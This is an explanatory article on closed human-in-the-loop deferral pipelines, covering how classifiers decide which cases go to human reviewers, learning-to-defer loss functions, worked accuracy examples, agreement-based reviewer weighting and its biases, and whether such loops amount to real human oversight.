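# Closed human-in-the-loop deferral pipelines: systems in which a model hands cases to people and learns from their answers

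## What is a closed deferral pipeline?

A deferral pipeline is a decision system in which a machine-learning model answers some cases itself and hands the others to people, called reviewers. A case is one item that needs a decision, such as a social media post that may break the rules, a chest X-ray, a card payment or a job application. The deferrer is the rule that assigns each case to the model or to a particular reviewer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give the example of Facebook's content moderation, in which an algorithm filters the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of moderators screens the rest.

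A model learns from labels, which are answers attached to past cases. A deferral pipeline is closed when those labels come from the same reviewers who take the deferred cases. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) named this arrangement in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, with organisations in mind that have no separate record of correct answers. A closed pipeline has no source of ground truth (the correct answers to cases) outside its own reviewers.

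In their example, a company wants to automate part of its recruitment and assigns a few employees to help. No existing dataset of past applicants suits the company's specific needs, so the employees judge the first applicants and the model trains on their judgements. The model then takes over a growing share of the decisions. When it is not confident about an applicant, the decision still goes to one or more employees, whose accuracy depends on their fields of expertise and their biases.

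### One case through the loop

Suppose the company has run its pipeline for a month and an application arrives for a post in the data team. The classifier (a model whose answers are categories, here "invite" and "reject") uses the application's features to estimate a 0.55 probability that "invite" is correct. The deferrer uses the same features to assign a weight to each possible decision-maker, including the classifier. It might assign 0.6 to a data engineer, 0.2 to the classifier and 0.2 split between two colleagues from sales. The pipeline draws one name according to those weights, or draws several and takes a majority vote. In this example, the engineer gets the case.

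The engineer may know things that the features do not capture, such as what a job title at a previous employer involved. In Keswani and colleagues' set-up, reviewers also have information that the classifier cannot use. The engineer rejects the applicant, and that becomes the company's decision.

The engineer's answer is also a label, which the pipeline stores with the application. Once a batch of cases has built up, the pipeline retrains both the classifier and the deferrer. The classifier becomes more likely to reject similar applicants. The deferrer gives more weight to people who agreed with the stored label and less to people who did not. The engineer agreed with it automatically, because the label was the engineer's own answer, so the deferrer becomes more likely to pick the engineer for similar applicants. These changes improve the pipeline if the engineer judged well, but nothing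 inside the loop exposes the mistake if the engineer did not.

In this design, if the case had gone to the classifier, the classifier's prediction would have become the label. This is a pseudo-label, a model's prediction that later training treats as correct.

The share of cases that the model decides itself is its coverage. The company hopes coverage will rise, but how far it can rise depends on why the remaining cases are hard. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, distinguishes novelty from ambiguity. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, and more labels of the right kind help with that. In an ambiguous case, the model cannot recover the right answer from the features, sometimes because applicants who look identical on paper deserve different answers. If the right decision depends on something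 the application form never records, a thousand more labels will barely improve the classifier, and the company will need its reviewers indefinitely.

The paper's hiring pipeline is a hypothetical example. Keswani and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated reviewers, two in one experiment and forty in another. They explain that public datasets left out individual reviewers' decisions, lacked information on the reviewers' backgrounds, or could not be used to learn a reviewer's behaviour as cases arrive.

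### Open pipelines, active learning and decision support

Most research on deferral concerns open pipelines. Mozannar and Sontag assume a fixed training set in which each entry contains a case's features, its correct answer, and the reviewer's answer. A developer can use this data to measure how often the reviewer errs and on which kinds of case, and train the deferrer accordingly. Reviewers continue to decide cases after launch, but the method does not require their new answers.

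The hiring company lacks the middle entry of each triple. It can measure how often its employees agree with one another, but this doesn't show how often they are right, since three employees with the same blind spot would give the same wrong answers.

It is still common to assume an open pipeline. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, a theoretical paper from 2026, assumes labelled examples with observed reviewer answers and a fixed distribution of cases in use, and lists these assumptions among its limitations. Its analysis does not cover missing labels, reviewers whose behaviour changes or reviewers who are unavailable, all of which are likely to arise in a closed pipeline.

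Active learning resembles a closed pipeline more closely, because it also selects cases and asks people about them. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes the person in active learning as an oracle who labels the items the model is uncertain about, so that the model reaches good accuracy with fewer labelled examples. The person's answer is used to train the model. In a closed pipeline the answer also decides somebody's application, and the two purposes can conflict, because the case that would teach the model most is not always one that the available reviewers can judge well. Mozannar and Sontag compare their open setting to active learning with a weak labeller (the reviewer) and a strong one (the ground truth). In those terms, a closed pipeline has only the weak labeller.

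In decision support, a person decides every case and the model advises. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, distinguishes this from partial automation, which aims to free people from making a large volume of decisions. It also notes that "human-in-the-loop" often refers to interactive training, in which people's input improves the model, so the same term can describe quite different divisions of labour.

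Natarajan and colleagues sort such systems by who holds control. In one of their examples, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain, a program flags the diabetes as a reason to reconsider, and the physician decides. The treatment would go ahead without the program. In fraud detection, software flags suspicious transactions for people to confirm, and in automated grading, an instructor reviews the uncertain cases. They class both of these as automation. A deferral pipeline belongs with these two because, although its reviewers make real decisions, software determines which decisions reach them.

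### From the reject option to the closed pipeline

In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for machines that read characters on business documents, with numerals in magnetic ink as the practical application (reprinted in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). The machine could reject a character instead of naming it. Chow assigned the largest loss to a misreading, a smaller one to a rejection and the smallest to a correct reading, and defined the best machine as the one with the lowest expected loss. Chow's 1970 paper worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections. Its rule was to reject whenever the probability of error exceeds a set threshold.

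Rules of this kind usually apply the same penalty to every rejection, whoever handles the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, saw that as the flaw. If a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, a fixed-penalty rule passes those patients to the doctor, even when the doctor is worse at detecting it and the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore made the penalty for passing on a case depend on how well the decision-maker is likely to do on it, and called this learning to defer. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the decision-maker's expected loss is constant. Their method still required known correct answers, and it treated the decision-maker as a fixed black box.

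*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering, in 2016, the joint training of a predictor and a deferral function. Mozannar and Sontag then supplied a training objective for problems with many categories and proved that its ideal solution matches the best possible split of cases between classifier and reviewer. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) extended deferral to several reviewers at once, each with their own expertise and biases. Their method worked even when some of the reviewers' earlier answers were missing, but it needed the true label for every training case. A year later the same three researchers removed the need for true labels, which made the pipeline closed.

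Some of the newest work relaxes other assumptions instead. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with reviewers who vary over time, but its experiment on images with real human labels still scores each reviewer against the known correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers reviewers whose behaviour drifts.

### Why closing the loop makes the problem harder

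Closed deferral pipelines are difficult mainly because the model learns from reviewers who make mistakes, gets their labels only for the cases it defers, and can defer only as many cases as they can review.

In an open pipeline, a reviewer's mistake on a deferred case affects only that case, but in a closed pipeline it also becomes a training example and can lead to wrong decisions on similar cases that no person sees. Early mistakes are a particular problem because the model has little else to learn from at that stage. Keswani and colleagues warn that large errors or biases in the first rounds can slow training or prevent it from converging. Taking a majority vote helps when reviewers err independently, but not when most of them are biased against the same group of applicants, because their biased answer is then recorded as correct.

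Labels are selective when they exist only for the cases the system chose to send for review. If the hiring model wrongly becomes confident that people with long career breaks should be rejected, it stops deferring their applications. Employees no longer see these applicants, so they provide no new labels that could correct the model.

Review capacity is the number of cases that the reviewers can finish in a given time, and the company's employees presumably have other work. Their time produces both decisions and labels, so if the company defers fewer cases to save hours, it also gets fewer new labels. Each mistaken label then has more influence on retraining. Keswani and colleagues assign a cost to each reviewer's answer, which makes the deferrer less likely to choose expensive reviewers but doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer is given in a day.

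### Does the loop provide oversight?

People act at two points in a closed pipeline, deciding and labelling, but *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to inferring from such roles that the whole system is under human supervision. It compares the casual use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because the phrase implies safety without specifying what the human can do. It traces part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, such as the one an operator uses to steer a remote robot, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery. Someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague only receives information, usually with no expectation of acting on it.

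Wilson and colleagues accept that interactive machine learning contains a real loop, because people's feedback changes the machine, but they insist that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". They also claim that such systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings, but offer no survey of deployments. Their point about oversight does not depend on that claim, because a loop can improve a model's accuracy without giving anyone in it the authority to halt or overrule the model.

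Deferral gives a reviewer some power. A reviewer who handles a case alone decides the outcome and can use information that the model lacks. The reviewer's answer also has some influence on later versions of the model. On a committee, each reviewer has only one vote, and in the design of Keswani and colleagues the classifier can vote too.

The reviewer has a say only in deferred cases. In the formal set-up of Madras and colleagues, the decision-maker outputs any prediction the model makes and cannot veto it. The deferral step does not let a reviewer call up a case the model has already decided, change the rule that selects cases, or switch the system off. An organisation can grant those powers, but only by adding them separately. As the pipeline succeeds, its coverage rises, so the reviewer has a say in fewer cases.

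Keswani and colleagues (2021) are more hopeful. They suggest that having people in a pipeline ensures timely audits of its predictions, and cite a child-maltreatment hotline where human reviewers often flagged erroneous risk scores. But the hotline used the scores for decision support, so staff saw the score when they made each decision and could notice when it looked wrong. A deferral pipeline withholds from reviewers the cases on which the model is confident, including the confident errors they would most need to see.

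The label "human in the loop" can also have legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law ties certain rights, including a right to an explanation, to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the hiring pipeline, those rights could apply to an applicant whom the classifier rejected on its own but not to the next one, whom the engineer rejected. The company could truthfully tell both applicants that its system has a human in the loop, but neither would learn from this who made the decision.

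## How does the system decide who takes a case?

The simplest deferrer is a confidence threshold. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. The organisation chooses a threshold, say 0.7, and the pipeline defers every case where the classifier's confidence is below it. This is Chow's rejection rule in another form, because a confidence below 0.7 means an estimated chance of error above 0.3.

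A threshold doesn't account for how good the reviewer is. Suppose three applications reach the hiring company, and the model and the available reviewer have the following true chances of judging each one correctly.

| Application | Model | Reviewer | Threshold of 0.7 | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | Model decides | Model decides |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
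| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | Reviewer decides | Model decides |
| Expected accuracy | | | 0.75 | 0.783 |

The threshold defers B and C, which gives an expected accuracy of (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.75. Deferring C is a mistake, because the reviewer has a 0.50 chance of being right and the model has a 0.60 chance. A rule that gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right defers only B and reaches (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.783. Moving the threshold would not help, because the model is equally confident about B and C, so any threshold defers both or neither.

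### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag express the aim as a single loss for the classifier and the deferrer together:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

Here x is the case's features, y the correct answer, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the reviewer's. The deferrer's output r(x) is 1 if it defers and 0 if it does not. Each bold 1 equals one when the statement in its brackets is true and zero otherwise, so only one of the two terms can be nonzero for any case. A case's loss is 1 if the pipeline's answer is wrong. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over all cases, so L is the error rate of the whole pipeline.

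The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. If the model keeps the case, it should give the most probable answer, and its chance of error is one minus that probability. If the reviewer takes the case, the chance of error is one minus the reviewer's chance of being right. The pipeline should therefore defer exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side depends only on x because the deferrer has to choose before the reviewer opens the file. A reviewer who knows what an unusual job title means will be right more often on applications that list it, and a deferrer can learn that pattern without knowing what the title means.

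### Why training needs a surrogate

The pipeline has to learn these probabilities, but the loss above is poorly suited to training. Neural networks learn by making small changes to their parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. A small change usually leaves every decision the same, so the error rate stays constant and provides no direction for the next change. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Mozannar and colleagues that, even for linear models, finding the best classifier and deferrer is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

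A surrogate is a smooth loss that stands in for the real one during training. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a task with K answers the network produces K + 1 scores, and the softmax function turns them into positive shares p that add up to 1. The loss on one training example is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the correct answer's share grows. The second term applies only when the reviewer was right, and it falls as the share for deferring grows. When the reviewer was wrong, raising the correct answer's share reduces the first term and also lowers the share for deferring, because the shares add up to a fixed total.

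With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training settles at a share for each answer equal to its probability divided by 1 + a, and a share for deferring equal to a divided by 1 + a, where a is the reviewer's chance of being right. For application B, the shares are 0.32 for the likelier answer, 0.22 for the other and 0.46 for deferring, so the reviewer takes it. For application C, they are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the model keeps it. All the shares have the same denominator, so choosing the largest always reproduces the optimal rule.

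Researchers call a surrogate consistent if pushing it towards its minimum also pushes the pipeline's error rate towards the lowest possible value. This guarantee is limited in practice because real networks can't represent every function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that this family of losses lacks a further property, realizable consistency. Minimising a surrogate with that property would find a classifier and deferrer that together make no errors, provided such a pair exists among models of the chosen type.

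### Joint training or a finished model

Mozannar and Sontag's loss trains the classifier and the deferrer together, instead of training the classifier first and then fitting a deferrer around it. Joint training helps most when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In one of their examples, the data contain two groups, the reviewer judges the larger group perfectly, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. If the classifier is trained alone, its boundary is a compromise that fits neither group well. Joint training allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the reviewer.

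In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat separately trained confidence models by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06), but only with a setting that made the classifier ignore every example the reviewer had got right. With the standard loss, joint training only matched the separate models. Joint training did help when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew five of ten categories and guessed at the rest, the joint system reached 70.12% accuracy and the separate one 62.33%.

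Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that a classifier which specialises in the cases it keeps, and neglects those it defers, cannot advise the people who decide the deferred cases. It is also a poor substitute when reviewers are suddenly unavailable. In a closed pipeline, specialisation can also make it harder to raise coverage, because the classifier would have to take over the cases it now neglects.

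The two-stage approach keeps the classifier general. Madras and colleagues describe a basic version for yes-or-no tasks, which adds two thresholds to an existing model and defers every case whose score is between them. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive such thresholds from costs in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, deferring lowers the expected cost when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of the error. The threshold is therefore 0.01 when the model predicts a safe day and 0.333 when it predicts a warm one. For example, a 5% chance of error sends a "safe" prediction to review but not a "warm" one.

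Yu and colleagues then tested more elaborate deferrers. One was a separate model trained to estimate the chance of error from six kinds of uncertainty signal. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but its cost was 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and it sent 44% of days to review, against 31%. The threshold that mattered was a 0.01 chance of error, and the separate model had only 1,195 examples from which to learn such small risks. Two learned deferral losses, adapted for use with the finished model, had costs of 1.048 and 1.310, both higher than the cost of sending every day to a perfect reviewer.

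These results make confidence a serious baseline when a model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. They are weaker evidence about the advantage of knowing the reviewer, because the simulated reviewer was equally accurate on every case and nothing like application C could arise.

Deferring a group of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. In the same experiments, the model was already right on 93.05% of the deferred cases. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the system's accuracy from 0.927 to 0.913, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 0.936.

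Confidence is a worse guide to errors when the data are unfamiliar. When Yu and colleagues applied the river model to ten other stations, it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, but Chow's rule deferred only 8.2% to 35.6%. Their added check for inputs unlike the training data flagged every day at every station. Sending everything to review gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time.

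Accurate deferral can also be unfair. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and simulated a reviewer who was 90% accurate both on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier's false-positive rates for the two groups differed by 0.226, and the reviewer's by 0.03. The gap grew to 0.449 when a deferrer combined the classifier and the reviewer by comparing confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag's joint method did not significantly reduce the gap.

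### Setting a threshold for a target coverage

An organisation often starts from the share of cases it wants to automate. To reach 80% coverage, it can run the model on recent cases not used in training, sort them by confidence and set the threshold so that 20% fall below it. If the deferrer also estimates the reviewer's accuracy, the organisation can instead sort cases by the reviewer's estimated chance of being right minus the model's, and defer the top 20%.

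In the three-case example, those differences are −0.05 for A, +0.25 for B and −0.10 for C. If the company has to defer two of the three cases, it should send B and A, for an expected accuracy of 0.767. A confidence threshold at the same coverage sends B and C, for an expected accuracy of 0.75. Coverage stays on target only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Retraining also changes the scores, so a closed pipeline has to set the threshold again after each round.

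Muric and Minton study yes-or-no tasks with a lower and an upper threshold and a fixed review budget. If a case has probability p of being a "yes", a perfect reviewer removes an expected error of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This is largest at 0.5, so reviewing the cases nearest 0.5 gives the greatest accuracy for the budget. The best band between the thresholds moves if the goal is to maximise F1, a score that balances missed positives against false alarms, because the cut-off that maximises F1 is never above 0.5. In their simulations of 10,000 cases, reviewing 20% gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. These results assume calibrated scores and reviewers who make no mistakes.

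In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) fix a tolerable error rate and look for the highest coverage that stays within it. Setting a target coverage instead would leave the error rate unknown. In their setting, one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first component can try again, up to a set number of attempts. Before launch, experts judge a sample of the answers that candidate rules would release.

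Each candidate rule must then pass a statistical test. Suppose the tolerated error rate is 5% and experts find no errors in 59 released answers. A rule with a true error rate of 5% would produce no errors in a sample that size just under 5% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the real rate is lower. Testing many rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence for each. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated coverage.

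On questions about financial reports, average coverage rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert judgements accumulated, with errors in about 1.20% of released answers. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.30% of the questions. The approach suits a closed pipeline in one respect, because Cho and Sun define a correct answer as one that meets the experts' standard. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the experts' judgements. It also depends on the AI components staying fixed, so an organisation that retrains its model would need to collect new judgements.

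### Choosing among several reviewers

With several reviewers, the optimal rule compares the model's confidence with the accuracy of the best reviewer for that case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* also accounts for what reviewers charge, by adding a fixed fee for asking to the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1, a model that is 75% accurate on some application has an expected loss of 0.25. A reviewer who is 85% accurate and charges 0.10 has the same expected loss. A second reviewer who is 80% accurate and charges 0.02 has an expected loss of 0.22, and should get the case.

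In 2021, Keswani and colleagues introduced a method that uses weights like those in the hiring example but adds them up instead of drawing a name. For a yes-or-no question, the system totals the weights of everyone who answered "yes" and converts the total into a probability, which is above one half when the total is above 0.5. The training loss combines the classifier's own error with the error of this weighted answer. They proved that each training step favours the reviewers who answered correctly. One variant limits how many people may see a case. The method beat the alternatives both with simulated reviewers and on an offensive-language dataset for which the researchers collected crowdworkers' labels.

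A small committee can decide a case by majority vote, but adding reviewers does not always make it more accurate. Three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Asking the strongest reviewer alone would then be more accurate, and the company would pay one fee instead of three.

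Adding reviewers also exposes a weakness in the softmax surrogate. Its standard extension adds a term for every reviewer who answered correctly, so an example that eight reviewers got right has nine terms instead of one and affects training about nine times as strongly. The surrogate also divides a single total among the possible answers and all the reviewers, so a larger share for one leaves less for the rest. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* tests the consequences on small photographs with simulated reviewers who largely duplicate one another. The pipeline's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 reviewers to 71.2% with 32, although the classifier alone reached about 91%.

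To fix this, the paper proposes estimating each reviewer's accuracy separately, as its own yes-or-no prediction, and comparing the estimates only when assigning a case. This "decoupled" loss is also consistent, and it kept accuracy near 92% at every team size. The gap between the two losses was much smaller on photographs with real people's answers, where accuracy was 96.2% with the new loss and about 95.6% with the old, against 89% for the classifier alone. That experiment trained only the final layer of an already trained network, which may have limited the harm from the older loss.

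Consistency can also fail when the system has a second decision to make. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses a reviewer and also decides whether to buy that reviewer extra information. A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the first choice by a loss for the second. Suppose the first reviewer has an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first reviewer without the information. But one version of the product loss rates the first reviewer at 0.60 and the second at 0.40, where lower is better, so it picks the second. The 0.90 option counts against the first reviewer even though the system would never use it. Montreuil and colleagues replace the product with a loss that they prove consistent.

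### The data these methods demand

Leitão and colleagues object that most of this theory assumes data that working organisations do not have. In fraud detection, for example, analysts might review only the most difficult 5% of purchases. Learning to defer needs an analyst's answer for every purchase in the training set, including the easy ones that analysts would not normally review. It may also need an answer from every analyst on a team, and if all n analysts review every deferred purchase, the team can review only 1/n as many. The methods also need correct labels from a source other than the analysts.

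Mozannar and Sontag had already tried to reduce the first demand. They used 5,000 images with human answers and 50,000 without. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when the human would be wrong, and used its predictions in place of the missing human answers in the larger set. The resulting pipeline was 96.29% accurate, compared with 95.09% for a method based on confidence scores.

However, they had chosen the 5,000 images at random. Leitão and colleagues argue that filling gaps this way fails when the answered cases differ systematically from the rest, as they do once a deferrer is running. If the engineer at the hiring company sees only applications the model is uncertain about, the engineer's record is poor evidence of how well they would judge ordinary ones. A closed pipeline is designed to retrain the deferrer on its own history, but it therefore cannot do so safely.

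Several later methods need fewer human answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* credits Hemmer and colleagues (2023) with addressing scarce data, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the same problem for a population of reviewers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports that Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing answers and refitting the model to those estimates. Its own method trains no deferrer and instead assigns cases using conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers designed to include the correct one at a chosen rate.

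Needing fewer answers only partly meets the objection. Expectation-maximisation can handle answers that are not missing at random if the features explain which ones are missing, but its estimates for kinds of case that no reviewer ever sees are still guesses. Correct labels are also still necessary. Mozannar and Sontag's gap-filling model learns from examples marked "reviewer right" or "reviewer wrong", and the hiring company has no independent answers to mark them against.

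## What happens when the reviewers are the only source of labels?

A closed pipeline has to work out which reviewers to trust without independent labels to check them against. The simplest method is to treat the pipeline's own decision as correct and count reviewers as right when they agree with it. In a 2022 paper on closed pipelines, Keswani and colleagues showed that this method can preserve the reviewers' biases. They propose giving the deferrer some outside information, before training starts, about which reviewers suit which kinds of case.

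### Rewarding agreement

Suppose a pipeline has m possible decision-makers, counting the classifier, and the deferrer gives them weights that add up to 1. If the pipeline knew the correct answer to each case, it could raise the weight of everyone who got it right and lower the weight of everyone who got it wrong. Earlier deferral methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, all work roughly this way. In a closed pipeline, the same rule has to use the pipeline's aggregate answer ŷ:

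$$D(x)_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} D(x)_i+\delta_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } e_i=\hat y\\ D(x)_i-\delta_{\text{penalty}} & \text{if } e_i\neq\hat y\end{cases}$$

Here D(x)ᵢ is the weight of decision-maker i on a case with features x, and eᵢ is that decision-maker's answer. The reward and penalty keep the total weight at 1. The aggregate answer can come from a single draw, a majority vote among k draws, or a weighted vote of everyone. The classifier also trains on ŷ.

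Claim 2.3 in the paper concerns a pipeline with two groups of cases and one reviewer per case. A share α of the reviewers, more than half, always judge group 1 correctly but guess on group 0. The others are always correct on group 0 but guess on group 1. The deferrer starts with no information about which reviewers are which, so it weights them equally. If α is 0.75, accuracy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 on group 1 and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 on group 0. The gap is 0.25, or α − 0.5 in general. According to the claim, training does not shrink this gap in expectation.

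For example, suppose a pipeline has four reviewers, each with a weight of 0.25. Ann always labels cases from group 0 correctly, while Ben, Cat and Dan guess. When a case from group 0 arrives, the pipeline draws one reviewer and uses their answer as the label. That reviewer automatically agrees with the label, so their weight rises by, say, 0.03, while the other three weights fall by 0.01 each.

- With probability 0.25 the pipeline draws Ann. Her weight rises to 0.28, and accuracy on group 0 becomes 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64.
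- With probability 0.75 it draws one of the others. Ann's weight falls to 0.24, and accuracy becomes 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62.

The expected accuracy is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.625, exactly where it started. The same cancellation happens with any number of reviewers. If δ is the reward, the expected change in accuracy on group 0 is

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{\alpha m\delta}{2(m-1)}\;-\;\alpha\cdot\frac{(1-\alpha)m\delta}{2(m-1)}=0$$

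Drawing a competent reviewer helps more than drawing a guesser hurts, but it happens proportionally less often, so the two effects cancel on average. The same is true for cases from group 1.

The published proof covers only the first step from equal weights. On later steps the average stays at 0.625, at least until some weight reaches 0 or 1, but individual pipelines drift away from it. A reviewer with weight w has an expected gain of 0.03w − 0.01(1 − w), which is positive above w = 0.25 and negative below it, so an early lead tends to grow, whoever has it. If one person eventually takes every case in group 0, each of the four reviewers is equally likely to be that person, because the update never depends on who is right, and there is a three in four chance that the person is someone who guesses.

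Asking a committee does not necessarily help. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all judge a case from group 0, and Ben and Cat are guessing, so each matches Ann's answer half the time. All three are then in the majority equally often (75% of the time), and the rewards don't distinguish Ann from the others. Agreement favours competence only when a committee contains at least two competent people. A shared prejudice would be worse than guessing. If it led Ben and Cat to give the same wrong answer, Ann would lose weight every time she was right and they were wrong.

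Fairness methods that work in an open pipeline run into the same difficulty in a closed one. Keswani and colleagues (2021) trained one version of their deferrer to minimise the higher of the two groups' error rates. With 20 simulated reviewers, this raised overall accuracy from 0.92 to 0.98 and nearly closed the gap between the groups, but the training needed correct labels. If errors were measured against the pipeline's own answers, a group that all the reviewers misjudge in the same way would appear to have no errors.

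### Starting from a similarity prior

The proposed remedy is a function called dSim, which gives each reviewer a score between 0 and 1 for each category of case. The deferrer's starting weights are proportional to these scores. For the hiring company, dSim could compare an employee's field with the job the applicant wants, so that a data engineer scores 1 for data jobs and a salesperson scores 0. For content moderation, it could compare the dialect a reviewer writes in with the dialect of the post.

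The effect on the starting gap depends on how sharply the scores separate good reviewers from bad ones. In the example with α = 0.75, suppose dSim is 1 for reviewers who are competent on a group and γ for those who guess.

| γ | Accuracy, group 0 | Accuracy, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.929 | 0.229 |
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.984 | 0.099 |
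| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

A vague prior improves accuracy for both groups but barely narrows the gap between them. (The paper states that the gap is always at least γ/2. That can't be right, because at γ = 1 it would have to be at least 0.5.)

Keswani and colleagues propose two ways to use the prior. One, Strict-Matching, uses it only to initialize the deferrer, by fitting the deferrer's network to the dSim scores on unlabeled cases. Then, for each new case, it collects answers, aggregates them with the current weights and stores the result as a label. After every B cases, it updates the classifier and the deferrer on the stored labels, using the agreement rule.

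Smooth-Matching keeps the prior in use and fades it out. At case t, it mixes the dSim weights and the learned weights, with a share for the prior of

$$\mu=\frac{T_d}{t+T_d}$$

The constant T_d controls how quickly the prior's influence declines. The prior has half the influence after T_d cases and a quarter after 3T_d cases. This schedule is meant to make the pipeline rely on the prior while the learned weights are poor, and later give it more room to find good reviewers whom the prior missed.

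### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 2.5 is about exploiting the prior. If dSim scores the most accurate reviewer on some category higher than everyone else by at least β, a training step raises that reviewer's weight by at least 2βδ in expectation. The smaller this margin, the slower the pipeline learns to rely on its best reviewer.

The factor of 2 is a mistake, because the proof counts β twice. With four decision-makers at weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and the same reward and penalty as before, the leader's expected gain is 0.4 × 0.03 − 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. That is βδ, half the stated amount, so the leader still gains on average, but more slowly than stated.

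A more serious limitation is that the proof never uses the assumption that the favoured reviewer is accurate. It shows only that the reviewer who starts with the highest weight is expected to gain more. If dSim favours the wrong reviewer, the same calculation gives that reviewer's weight the same growth rate, so the theorem describes how training amplifies any prior, good or bad.

Theorem 2.6 is about discovering good reviewers whom the prior underrates. It considers a reviewer who is always right on some category but starts with a small weight ε. The other condition is that accurate reviewers together hold more than half of the starting weight, so that the committee's answer is usually right. The reviewer's weight is then supposed to rise, in expectation, if

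$$\varepsilon>1-\left(1-\frac{k}{2m}\right)^{1/k}$$

where k is the size of the committee. With 40 reviewers, a classifier and committees of five, the threshold is about 0.0125, or roughly half of an equal share. This is too generous, at least for a committee of one. There the formula gives 1/(2m), but the four-reviewer example shows that a weight grows only above an equal share, 1/m. And a reviewer whom the prior gives no weight at all never meets the condition, however good that reviewer is.

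### The cluster experiment

For the simpler of two experiments, Keswani and colleagues generated 2,000 points on a plane, half of them orange and half blue. The task was to predict each point's label, 0 or 1. Among the orange points, the two labels formed separate clumps that a classifier could learn to tell apart. The labels of the blue points were random, so no classifier could exceed an overall accuracy of 0.75. One simulated reviewer was always right on orange points and right 20% of the time on blue ones, and the other had the reverse accuracies. Only the reviewers could see the colours, but the deferrer could see where each point was.

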